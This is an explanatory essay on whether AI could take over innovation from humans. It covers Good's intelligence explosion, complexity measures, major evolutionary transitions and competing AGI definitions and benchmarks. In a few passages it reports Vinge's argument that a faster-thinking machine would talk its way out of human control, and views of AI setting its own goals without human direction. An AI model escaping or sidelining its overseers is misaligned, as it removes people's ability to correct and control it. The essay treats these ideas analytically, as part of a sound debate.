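# Could AI take over innovation from humans, and what would count as surpassing human-level performance?

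## What does it mean for AI to take over innovation?

Innovation is the production of new things or ideas that work well enough to last and be built on. For most of Earth's history it came from biological evolution, which produced photosynthesis, eyes and wings through mutation and natural selection. Human culture later became a much faster source, producing most of the world's technology, science and art. Since the 1950s, some mathematicians and computer scientists have expected artificial intelligence (AI) to become the main source of innovation.

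The phrase "take over innovation" can describe quite different outcomes. It could mean that a machine predicts which molecules are poisonous better than any chemist, or that a machine decides which diseases deserve a cure. Writers on the subject, including the earliest, have often switched between these two meanings without saying so.

### Good's argument

In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that once engineers had a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one (*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good, 1959). He predicted that an "explosion" would follow, in which people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and nobody would need to work. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so it was important to give the machines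 the aim of serving human beings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) added that medicine would then leap ahead from one month to the next, and that human scientists might have only a minor role.

The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes up one short paragraph, which breaks down into five steps:

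1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

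Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, one that surpasses all people at everything intellectual, already includes engineering, but it gives no reason to think that such a machine is possible. Good argued for that separately, based on guesses about cost. In 1962 he supposed that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought one with the intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. In 1965 he thought it fairly probable that ultraintelligence would cost twice as much as a machine of ordinary human intelligence. His dates were wrong. He guessed 1978 in the earlier essay and gave better than even odds for the twentieth century in the later one. But his argument doesn't depend on a date, so the failed forecasts don't refute it.

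The definition also compares the machine with any one person, but a drug company employs thousands of people and draws on two centuries of published chemistry. A machine could surpass each of those people and still invent less than the company does.

The third step may not hold, because a machine that can design better machines than any human engineer can may still be unable to design one better than itself. Even if it can, the fourth step requires the gains to continue, and they would taper off if each improvement made the next one much harder to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, later recast Good's paragraph as a question about returns. He asked how much more intelligence a machine gains when it applies its intelligence to improving its own design, and called this an open problem.

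Better machine design would not necessarily speed up invention in general, because some inventions have to wait for experiments, money or patients. An editorial note at the end of the 1962 essay adds that certain problems, such as psychical research, might resist even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. Good himself acknowledged that machines might retrieve information superbly but only ever write music and poetry that seemed uninspired by the standards of gifted people, though he bet against it.

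Good concluded that people would no longer "need" to invent, which leaves them free to go on doing so. His conclusion also requires the machine to be "docile", so he was describing a machine of unlimited talent whose owners still tell it what they want. He did not take docility for granted. He valued the machine at a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that the value might be negative, since the human race might become redundant.

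### Vinge and Schmidhuber

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, placed the same idea in a longer history. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each trial has to happen in the real world. People can run trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that machines that ran these trials faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. He used "singularity" to mean the point beyond which existing models of the future fail, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

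Vinge accepted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but rejected his idea that the machine could be docile. He argued that such a machine would be no more a tool of humankind than people are the tools of rabbits, and that a captive who thought a million times faster than its captors would eventually talk its way out. These are analogies, and their strength depends on how closely a machine resembles a prisoner. Vinge was more careful than many of his followers about speed. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight, so faster thinking alone might not be enough. He also described what would happen if the explosion never came. Computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody had managed to automate the design work, and the world would enter a golden age that was also the end of progress.

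The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratories developed a widely used neural network for speech and translation, goes further than either. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he described human civilisation as "an important step (but not the last one)" on the universe's path towards higher complexity, and he compared the coming step with the origin of life. Biologists disagree about whether complexity has any general tendency to grow. Schmidhuber expects AI systems to spread into space, where most of the matter and energy is, and expects people to play no significant part in that.

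Schmidhuber and Good differ widely on what goals machines should have. Good wanted to give them the aim of serving people. Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished AI systems that are human tools from systems that set their own goals, as babies do when they invent small experiments. He claimed that a system without this freedom will never become as smart as one that has it. He supports his larger claim with a trend and some prototypes. Computing gets about ten times cheaper every five years, he says, and his group has built simple "artificial scientists" that earn rewards for setting and solving new problems. The trend measures the price of calculation, not how many good ideas the calculation yields, and the step from a curious program to a colonised galaxy is entirely extrapolation.

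### Three claims and one laboratory

One possible outcome is task superiority, in which AI does better than people on tasks that people have set and can score. Suppose chemists at a drug laboratory give an AI system a list of molecules and ask which ones will kill a certain bacterium without harming human cells. They test the molecules and find that the system is right more often than the laboratory's best chemist.

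Some years later, the system proposes molecules that nobody has ever made. It plans how to make them, directs the robots that carry out the work, and uses the results to propose the next batch. The managers still choose the disease, decide which side effects they will tolerate, and select the molecules that go to trial. This is delegated innovation, in which AI does most of the inventing while people choose the goals and decide what to keep.

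Going from prediction to design can be a small step. Schmidhuber describes a network that learns from past chemical reactions to predict what a given combination of substances, temperatures, pressures and catalysts will produce. Chemists then choose a goal, such as a material that captures carbon dioxide twice as well as the best known one, and run the network backwards to find conditions that might produce it. If those conditions fail in the laboratory, the failure becomes a new training example.

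In the last stage, the system switches from the bacterium to a wheat disease that nobody had asked it to study. It sets its own standard for a good result, keeps the findings that meet it, and plans the next decade of work from them. This would be autonomous innovation, in which AI systems generate, select and build on new things without people choosing the goals or deciding what to keep.

Superhuman skill, autonomy, intelligence and innovation do not always occur together. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since 1997 without being given the choice of what to invent. A laboratory run entirely by AI might be fully autonomous but discover less than its human rivals. Biological evolution has produced innovations for billions of years without intelligence.

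Good's definition describes task superiority in its broadest form, while his conclusion, which assumes a docile machine, describes delegated innovation. Vinge and Schmidhuber predict autonomous innovation. Scientists today can accept one of these claims and resist another. In the University of Tübingen's *Mario Krenn on AI in Science and artificial scientists* (2025), the physicist says that AI now suggests better physics experiments than people do, and he hopes to build artificial scientists, but he cannot imagine science without humans.

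AI could also take over innovation without anyone deciding on the whole change at once. *Ascended Economy?*, an essay from the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a hypothetical battery company that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, then its employees with robots, then its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each replacement is a sound decision for a profit-seeking firm. The drug laboratory's staff could give up control in the same way, one step at a time.

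### Models, agents and benchmarks

A narrow AI system handles one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting toxicity, while a general system handles many kinds, including some that its makers never planned for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, although definitions differ on which people and which tasks.

Most current systems are neural networks, which consist of very many simple, connected units. Training strengthens some connections and weakens others until the outputs improve. A language model is a neural network that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, which is enough for it to answer questions and write computer programs. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a goal, takes an action such as a database search, reads the result and chooses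 the next action. The software that supplies the model's tools and memory is called the harness. In a laboratory, a model can identify which molecule looks promising, and an agent can also order the ingredients and book the robot.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Their main weakness, which Good saw in 1965, is that a system can do well from memory. A chess program might beat a grandmaster with a memorised opening trap, and Good thought this would be a hollow victory. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game. This gives 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions and makes memorised openings useless. The laboratory has the same problem if its test molecules and their results already appear in the papers the system trained on.

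### Variation, selection and retention

Evolution, culture and AI work very differently, but each can produce new things through a cycle of variation, selection and retention. Variation creates new versions, selection filters them, and retention preserves the survivors so that the next round of variation starts from them. In biology, mutation and the mixing of parents' genes create variation, differences in survival and reproduction select among the variants, and inheritance retains the successful ones. In human culture, people alter a tool or a theory, test it or try to sell it, and teach others what worked.

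The laboratory runs the same cycle. Its candidate molecules are the variants, its tests and managers select among them, and its database stores the results. All three parts are necessary, because a laboratory without records would keep rediscovering the same molecules, and one that never rejected anything would accumulate useless ones.

Selection can happen without anyone intending it. In 1959 Good called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" and contrasted it with artificial selection, which people can control intelligently. Blind selection can also occur among machines. If laboratories copy whichever drug-design program finishes its work soonest, fast programs will spread, even if nobody wanted speed above all. Innovation is therefore autonomous when human choices no longer decide what survives, even if the machines have no wishes or ambitions.

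### Evidence for each claim

Task superiority is the easiest of the three claims to test. The laboratory would need to use molecules that nobody has tried, record the predictions before the experiments begin, and name the person or group it is comparing the system with. The chemists and the system would need the same information, and the laboratory should report any difference in the time or money they had. A win would then be good evidence about predicting toxicity, but it would not show who decided that toxicity was worth predicting.

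Evidence of delegated innovation would have to go beyond a score and cover whole projects, including abandoned ones, to show who proposed each idea, who corrected the mistakes and who discarded the failures. A log of hours or lines of code would not be enough, because a single remark from a chemist can redirect a year of automated work. The products also have to succeed outside the laboratory. Drugs must help patients, and other researchers must find the results worth building on. It would be useful to compare the laboratory with a similar one that works on the same disease without the AI system.

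Testing whether AI can innovate autonomously requires an experiment in which people stop choosing the projects. It has to run long enough to distinguish a continuing process from a burst of new work that soon becomes repetitive. Researchers who study open-endedness formally define such a process in terms of what an observer finds new and can learn from. But if chemists inspect the sealed laboratory each month and keep only the projects they like, they are selecting again. They could instead read the records after ten years and judge them without feeding their verdict back into the work.

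Even then, the text the system learned from and any rewards its makers first gave it would reflect human preferences, so investigators would have to show that its later goals did not simply repeat them. Human preferences could also enter through funding, since a sponsor who pays for electricity only at the laboratories they find interesting is deciding which research continues.

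## Does complexity grow, and has its main source changed before?

The obvious precedent for a possible AI takeover of innovation is the shift from biological evolution to human culture. People often describe one long trend in which evolution produced increasingly complex things and culture then did so faster. Whether this trend exists depends on what complexity means.

### Measuring complexity

Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, used a fertilised egg, a living adult and a dead adult to illustrate the difficulty of comparing complexity. All three contain the genome needed to build the animal. The two adults share an intricate anatomy, but only the living one behaves. Which is the most complex depends on whether one counts information, structure or behaviour.

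The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov precisely defined the complexity of a string of symbols as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million copies of the letter A need only a very short program, but a million random letters need one about as long as the string itself, because they contain no pattern that would shorten it. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore highest for random noise, and a page of gibberish counts as more complex than a page of a novel. The measure is useful for compressing files, but it can't be used to recognise an invention.

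In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, suggested measuring a string's complexity by computing time instead of program length. The logical depth of a string is roughly the number of steps a computer needs to print it from its shortest program. (Bennett also allowed programs slightly longer than the shortest, in case one of them runs much faster.) Noise is shallow, because its program just copies it out, and a string of a million As is shallow too. A table of the moon's positions over many centuries is deep, because a short program can produce it from the laws of motion, but only after a long calculation. Bennett showed that a quick process is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one, so depth is evidence of a long history. But no procedure can find the shortest program for every string, so nobody can calculate depth in general. Depth also doesn't measure usefulness, since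 a computer could spend a century on a pointless calculation and print a very deep result.

The biologist Jack Szostak made function part of the definition in 2003. His measure, functional information, depends on how rare it is for something to do a given job at least as well as a given level:

I = −log₂ F

Here F is the fraction of all possible configurations that reach the level, and the answer is in bits. Each extra bit means that successful configurations are half as common. For example, RNA is a chain molecule with four kinds of building block, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of length ten. If 64 of them bind to a target molecule with a certain strength, F is 1 in 16,384, or 2⁻¹⁴, so binding at that strength requires 14 bits of functional information. If only 4 sequences meet a stricter threshold, F falls to 1 in 262,144 and the functional information rises to 18 bits.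 The maximum for this length is 20 bits, when only one sequence meets the threshold, and the minimum is zero, when every sequence does.

Hazen and colleagues gave a similar example with ten-letter messages to a fire department. They guessed that about 1,000 messages, such as FIREONMAIN and some misspelled versions, would bring a fire engine to roughly the right place. There are about 141 trillion ten-letter strings, so each of these messages scores about 37 bits. A random string would summon nobody, so it scores zero, however hard it is to compress.

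Szostak also measured functional information in the laboratory, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025). He made many short RNA strands, kept those that bound best to a target, mutated them slightly and repeated the process. The functional information of the best strands rose towards the theoretical maximum. In later computer simulations with Hazen, functional information sometimes rose in sudden jumps.

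The measure has two serious limits. It applies to one function at a time, so an enzyme can score highly for speeding up one chemical reaction and zero for almost every other. Calculating it also requires knowing every possible configuration and how well each one works. That is feasible for short strands of RNA, but Hazen told Quanta Magazine that nobody can do it even for a single living cell. No one can therefore use the measure to determine whether an eye or a steam engine took more inventing.

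### Does evolution push towards complexity?

By almost any definition, the most complex organisms today are far more complex than those of three billion years ago. Biologists have long tended to see increasing complexity as evolution's general direction. *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* quotes the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea, who called this view "still the conventional wisdom".

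Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist, argued in *Full House* (1996) that random change can explain the record without any push towards complexity. He compared evolution to a drunkard who staggers at random between the wall of a bar and a gutter. The drunkard always ends up in the gutter because the wall blocks him on the other side. Life similarly began near the minimum complexity a living thing can have. Lineages that changed at random could move away from this minimum but not below it, so the complexity of the most complex organism would rise over time even if increases and decreases were equally common. Most organisms would stay near the minimum, and bacteria have remained the most common form of life.

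Whether something drives complexity upwards can be tested on lineages that start well above the minimum possible complexity. If something does, descendants should be more complex than their ancestors more often than they are simpler. McShea tested this on the backbones of mammals in 1993 and found no such bias. A study of one kind of bone in one group of animals can't show whether the bias exists across all of life, and selection may favour complexity in some lineages and simplicity in others. Gould's argument explains why the range of complexity widened, but not why the most complex organisms came to have eyes and brains.

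McShea later argued for a different kind of tendency. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), he and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed that variety increases whenever things vary and inherit their variations, unless selection or some other force prevents it. The pickets in a new fence are identical, but each one weathers differently, and after some years no two are alike. Similarly, two copies of a gene drift apart as each collects its own mutations. McShea and Brandon defined complexity as the number of different kinds of parts, or how much the parts differ, so the old fence is more complex than the new one even though it works no better. In living things, selection constantly removes harmful differences, so this tendency could exist everywhere and still produce no overall trend.

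Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, went much further and proposed a new law of nature. Under this law, a system's functional information will increase if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. The law covers any system whose parts can combine in a vast number of ways, where some process keeps producing new combinations and some combinations last longer than others. They count stars and minerals as such systems, as well as life. The oldest minerals in the universe came in about 20 kinds, and Earth now has more than 5,900.

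Part of this is true by definition. If selection favours RNA that binds more strongly, the survivors will bind more strongly, and because strong binders are rarer, functional information rises. But the definition doesn't guarantee that selection will keep favouring better performance. Wong and colleagues gave reasons why it might. New ingredients can widen the range of possible combinations, as happened when photosynthesis added oxygen to the air. Rivals can also force each other to improve, as viruses and cells have done for billions of years. However, Wong and colleagues accepted that evolution can slow or stop, for example when a planet freezes.

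Michael Lynch, an evolutionary geneticist, attacked the proposal in a critique quoted at length in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (2025), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True. He pointed out that many parasites have lost genes, and the post adds that tapeworms have lost their digestive system. Lynch attributes most of the extra machinery in complex cells to chance. In a small population, a slightly harmful mutation can spread because selection is too weak to remove it. For instance, after a gene duplicates, both copies may decay until the organism needs both to do what one did before. Ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, are more elaborate in animals and plants than in bacteria, but no faster or more accurate. The post agrees with most of this but objects to Lynch's claim that only a few lineages have become more complex, since most multicellular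 organisms have.

Parasites are weaker evidence against the law than they seem. Wong and colleagues accepted that selection for small genomes can remove some functions while the functional information of the selected function rises. Koonin (2016), in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, describes an experiment that shows how this could happen. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the RNA of a virus with the enzyme that copies it, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh test tube. The RNA eventually lost every gene for making proteins and kept only the signals that the enzyme recognises. It became better at getting copied in a test tube but could no longer make a virus. This reasoning reconciles parasites with the law, but it also means that functional information can rise while an organism becomes simpler.

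*Why Does Life Exist?* (2026), a preprint without peer review, accepts that separation and tries to prove a version of the law. In its model, systems face demands they have never met. If every set of demands is equally likely, each additional demand that a system could tolerate doubles its chance of survival. Survivors therefore tend to be systems that could tolerate many different demands, and these are rare, so functional information increases. The calculation does not include complexity. The doubling depends on complete ignorance about the future, but real organisms face some predictable conditions, such as winter.

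The law is also hard to test. The astrobiologist Sara Walker, who works on a rival measure of complexity, told Quanta Magazine that she could see no objective way to do it. Hazen replied that astronomers can't calculate the exact motions of the asteroid belt either, yet they can steer spacecraft through it. But astronomers can check their approximations against the asteroids' observed positions, and the law has no comparable record of tested predictions yet. Wong and colleagues suggest looking on Saturn's moon Titan for graphene, a form of carbon that could store hydrogen and so help maintain the chemistry that produces graphene. NASA's Dragonfly mission may be able to look for it. If graphene is found, researchers would still have to show that it persists because of this function and not just because the right ingredients are there.

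The greatest complexity on Earth has risen, but nobody has established that a general drive caused it. No established law supports Schmidhuber's expectation that the universe will move on from people to something more complex. The main source of innovation can change without such a law. Engineers came from a single lineage of apes, and bacteria didn't have to become more complex for that to happen.

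### Major transitions

Some changes in evolution altered how evolution itself worked. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called these major transitions in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. Koonin lists seven, taken from a later version by Szathmáry. Free-floating genes came together in simple compartments, which developed into cells like those of bacteria. One kind of cell then took in another and became the larger, more complex cell of animals and plants. Some of these larger cells acquired photosynthesis, and some gave rise to multicellular bodies. Certain animals, such as ants, formed colonies with a division of labour. Finally, one group of social animals acquired language.

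Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had two criteria in mind. One is a new kind of individual, made from things that used to reproduce separately. The ancestors of a liver cell lived and multiplied alone, but a liver cell's genes now reach the next generation only through the whole animal. Selection then acts on the whole, which needs ways to stop its parts from competing, and cancer occurs when these fail. The other criterion is a new way of storing or passing on information, such as joining separate genes into chromosomes so that many are copied together.

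Language clearly meets the criterion about information, because it let an animal pass on, for the first time, detailed knowledge about things that neither speaker nor listener could see. It doesn't meet the criterion about individuals, because people who speak a language still have their own children, and a village doesn't reproduce through a few of its members as an ant colony does through its queen. Koonin considers the theory's key insight to be that every transition creates a new level of selection, and by that standard language is the exception. Other lists leave humans out. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) compared proposals about the unlikely steps that led to humanity with the biologist Matthew Herron's list of major transitions, which includes the origins of life, complex cells and animal bodies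 but not *Homo sapiens*.

Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, prefer to call a change major if it altered what could evolve afterwards, and warn against doing so because it seems important to humans. Language arguably meets this test, but they point out that its origin is puzzling. Language is very useful once everyone has it but much less useful to the first speaker, and evolution can't select for future benefits. Transitions can begin with a modest benefit, however. Chromosomes may have spread because genes that travel together interfere with each other less, and they made large networks of genes possible only later. No one knows what the equivalent first benefit was for language.

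It is also unclear how much the transition depended on luck. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that humans appeared so late in the life of the sun because our evolution required one or more extremely improbable steps. Mills and colleagues propose instead that no step was especially improbable, but several had to wait until the Earth's surface became suitable. They don't claim to have refuted Carter. A new source of innovation is a rare accident if Carter is right, but may be a fairly predictable result of the right conditions if they are. The transition has happened only once on the only planet available for study, so there isn't yet enough evidence to tell which explanation is correct.

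### Culture and recombination

Language made it much easier for knowledge to accumulate. In cumulative culture, each generation learns what earlier ones found and adds to it. Chimpanzees learn from one another how to crack nuts with stones, but their technique has changed little compared with human techniques. Human knowledge can grow beyond what any one person could discover in a lifetime, or even understand.

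In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived on local plants and fish. The Yandruwandha showed them nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Traditional preparation removes much of the danger, but the explorers apparently left out some of the steps, and they wasted away while eating plenty of nardoo. The Yandruwandha didn't need to know about vitamins, because they had kept a method that worked and taught it to their children.

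Culture can change faster than genes for several reasons. A gene normally passes from parent to child, so even a very useful mutation needs many generations to spread, while a good tool can spread between strangers in an afternoon. Mutations arise regardless of what the organism needs, whereas people usually change a tool because something is wrong with it. People can reject most bad ideas by thinking them through, as Vinge pointed out, and they can combine ideas from unrelated sources.

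The archaeologist Charles Perreault tested the difference in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012) by comparing how fast human artefacts and animal bodies changed. Both seem to change faster when measured over short periods, which makes recent culture seem quicker than it is. Culture was still faster after he corrected for this and for the length of animal generations. However, his figures describe changes in measurements such as the size of a pot, which are not necessarily improvements. Culture has also changed slowly at times. People and their ancestors made broadly similar hand axes for more than a million years.

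In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur tried to explain why technology accelerated. He argued that every technology combines earlier ones and then becomes a possible part for others. For example, engineers built the electronic amplifier in 1912 from a vacuum tube and other existing components. The amplifier led to the oscillator, which made continuous radio transmission possible. Each new technology gives people more combinations to try, so invention can accelerate as technologies accumulate.

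Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak had built a small model of this process in 2006. Their program started with one simple logic component and a list of functions that circuits might perform. It wired parts together at random, kept the circuits that were useful for something on the list, and made them available as parts for later attempts. It eventually produced a circuit that could add eight-bit numbers, which would have been extremely unlikely without the simpler circuits. The experiment shows that random combination can invent a great deal once people have chosen which functions are useful, as Arthur and Polak did when they wrote the list.

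Recombination can't be the whole explanation, because something has to supply the first parts. Arthur argued that technologies also use natural phenomena, and that science keeps finding new ones. Nobody could build an X-ray machine until someone discovered X-rays. The number of possible combinations also grows far faster than anyone can test them, so progress depends on choosing well which ones to try. Evolution also reuses and combines existing parts. Feathers may have served for warmth and display before they helped animals fly, and complex cells came from a merger of simpler ones. But mergers between distant lineages are rare in animals, while engineers can directly combine unrelated technologies, such as a clock and an oven.

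### What changed hands

Biological evolution continued after culture became the faster source of new designs. Bacteria still evolve resistance to new antibiotics, often within years. Koonin makes the same point about the earlier transitions, after which simpler forms of life usually continued alongside the complex ones. Bacteria are still here some two billion years after the first complex cells. Culture became the main source of things such as boats, medicines and laws, which genes had never produced or had produced very slowly, while new species of beetle still come from biological evolution.

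Culture also continued to depend on evolution. Evolution supplied the brains and hands that made the first tools, and the wild plants that farmers turned into crops. Penicillin comes from a mould that used it against bacteria long before people used it as a medicine. This kind of dependence began before life did. Wong and colleagues note that minerals could not form until stars had made the elements, that life probably needed minerals, and that many technologies could not arise before human society.

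People also began to influence evolution. They bred wheat and dogs to suit themselves, and dairy farming gave an advantage to people whose genes let them digest milk as adults. Evolution had produced people, but it did not determine what they would do with their abilities, and they developed aims that differ from the ones natural selection would favour. For example, evolution shaped human desires in ways that tended to produce children, and people then invented contraception.

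If innovation passed to AI in the same sense, people would keep inventing, and AI would still rely on human knowledge and on power stations that people built. Human inventors might matter less and less to the overall result, just as biological evolution now matters little to engineering. But unlike natural selection, which had no preferences about culture and no way to restrain it, people have preferences about what AI does and can restrain it, at least as long as they control the laboratories and the electricity.

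## What would count as human-level or superhuman?

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technology. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do the thinking in almost any industrial or military operation. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently came up with the same term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do.

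"Position: Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that Legg's wording leaves it unclear which people and which tasks he had in mind. Anyone who wants to test a machine also has to decide how to combine its scores. In the drug laboratory, the system could be compared with a typical adult, the best chemist or the whole company. The tasks could include only predicting toxicity, or also planning a clinical trial. If the system predicts toxicity brilliantly but plans trials badly, someone has to decide whether its predictions make up for its planning.

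### Which people?

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate AI performance on a five-level scale. The table gives the minimum performance for each level and a narrow system they placed there.

| Level | Minimum performance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| Competent | Median of skilled adults | Siri |
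| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess) and AlphaGo (Go) |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's minimum on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues thought most earlier definitions of AGI, including Legg's, corresponded roughly to the Competent level.

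The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for instance, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This matters in the drug laboratory, where a typical adult could only guess which molecules are poisonous, so beating one would prove little. But the comparison group then changes with every task. A Competent AGI would match the median chemist at chemistry and the median lawyer at law, which neither the chemist nor the lawyer can do. Someone also has to decide how much skill qualifies a person for the group. The median chess player is much stronger if only tournament players count than if everyone who knows how the pieces move is included.

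Other researchers hold the comparison group fixed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses well-educated adults. Its standard covers what such people can often do and explicitly excludes their combined knowledge. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another paper from Google DeepMind, argues that existing tests lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes giving the same tasks, instructions and access to tools to the AI system and to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Researchers would then calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each of ten mental faculties.

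One result Burnell and colleagues describe is a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. This is much harder than being average overall. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The real share is higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but it is still well below half. A machine could therefore fail this test while performing better overall than most people in the sample.

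The comparator also needs tools, time and a budget. Burnell and colleagues would test an AI system together with its built-in tools. They acknowledge that this is awkward, because the same model then counts as more intelligent when it is given better tools, which is like saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Morris and colleagues raise the question of which tools the human should have. A self-driving car should probably be compared with a driver who has modern safety equipment, because that is the driver it would replace. By the same reasoning, the drug laboratory should compare its system with chemists who use the best available software, so the comparator will become harder to beat as that software improves.

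### Which tasks?

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Paid work is a sensible place to find tasks people care about, and wages give some indication of how much they care. Morris and colleagues object that intelligence also includes abilities without a clear market price, such as emotional understanding. They prefer to judge a system by what it could do rather than what it has earned, because law or custom might prevent it from doing a job it is capable of.

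The word "most" is unclear too, since it could refer to the number of jobs, the hours worked or the wages paid. The set of valuable tasks also changes as machines take them over. Companies once paid rooms full of people to do arithmetic, and almost nobody earns a living that way now. A definition based on economic value therefore needs to fix its list of tasks at a particular date, or tasks will drop off the list as they are automated.

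Surveys of AI researchers use two related definitions. Machines reach "high-level machine intelligence" when, without help, they can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They reach "full automation of labour" when they can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both include cost, so a machine that outperformed every chemist but cost ten times as much to run would not qualify.

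In a large 2023 survey, researchers' median forecasts for when machines could do all human work were 2047 when the question said "every task" and 2116 when it said "every occupation", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND research report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by noting that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but respondents had been told to consider feasibility and not adoption. The 69-year difference probably reflects what the two phrases bring to mind. "Every task" may suggest short exercises, while "every occupation" suggests surgeons and judges. Sarma and colleagues also found that rewording a single definition could move the median by ten to fifteen years, so these forecasts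 are poor evidence of when either milestone will arrive.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoided jobs altogether and tested the mental abilities that people bring to them. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many different tests and finding out which scores rise and fall together. From this they took ten domains:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
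- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving old ones accurately
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each domain contributes up to 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

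Burnell and colleagues use a different set of ten categories. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would measure it separately. A slow but accurate machine could therefore lose marks for speed under the other scheme but not under this one.

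Burnell and colleagues also left out creativity as a separate faculty. Psychologists often define a creative product as one that is both new and good, and they doubted that anyone could judge objectively whether a product is good. They would instead test some of the abilities involved, such as producing many different ideas and switching between ways of thinking. This is reasonable for a standardised test, but it limits what the test can show about innovation, because a system could reach the 99th percentile in all ten faculties without making anything that people wanted to keep.

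Most of these definitions exclude physical tasks. Morris and colleagues think physical ability makes a system more general but isn't necessary for AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus implicitly disagreed, since one of his five proposed tests for AGI was to work as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The others were to understand a film, understand a novel, write 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and translate ordinary mathematical proofs into symbols. Failing one of these tests might show that a system isn't generally intelligent, but Morris and colleagues doubt that passing all five would prove that it is. Because nobody can list every task that an intelligent system should manage, they suggest a "living" benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks that people can do and the system may not. A system would qualify as AGI when its remaining failures were too odd to matter in practice.

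### How to combine the scores

Suppose one system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, while another scores 90% in all ten. Researchers could combine each system's scores by taking the ordinary mean, the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) or the minimum.

| | Nine domains at 100%, one at 0% | All ten domains at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 90% |
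| Minimum | 0% | 90% |

The two systems have the same arithmetic mean because high scores offset low ones. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so it is zero if any score is zero.

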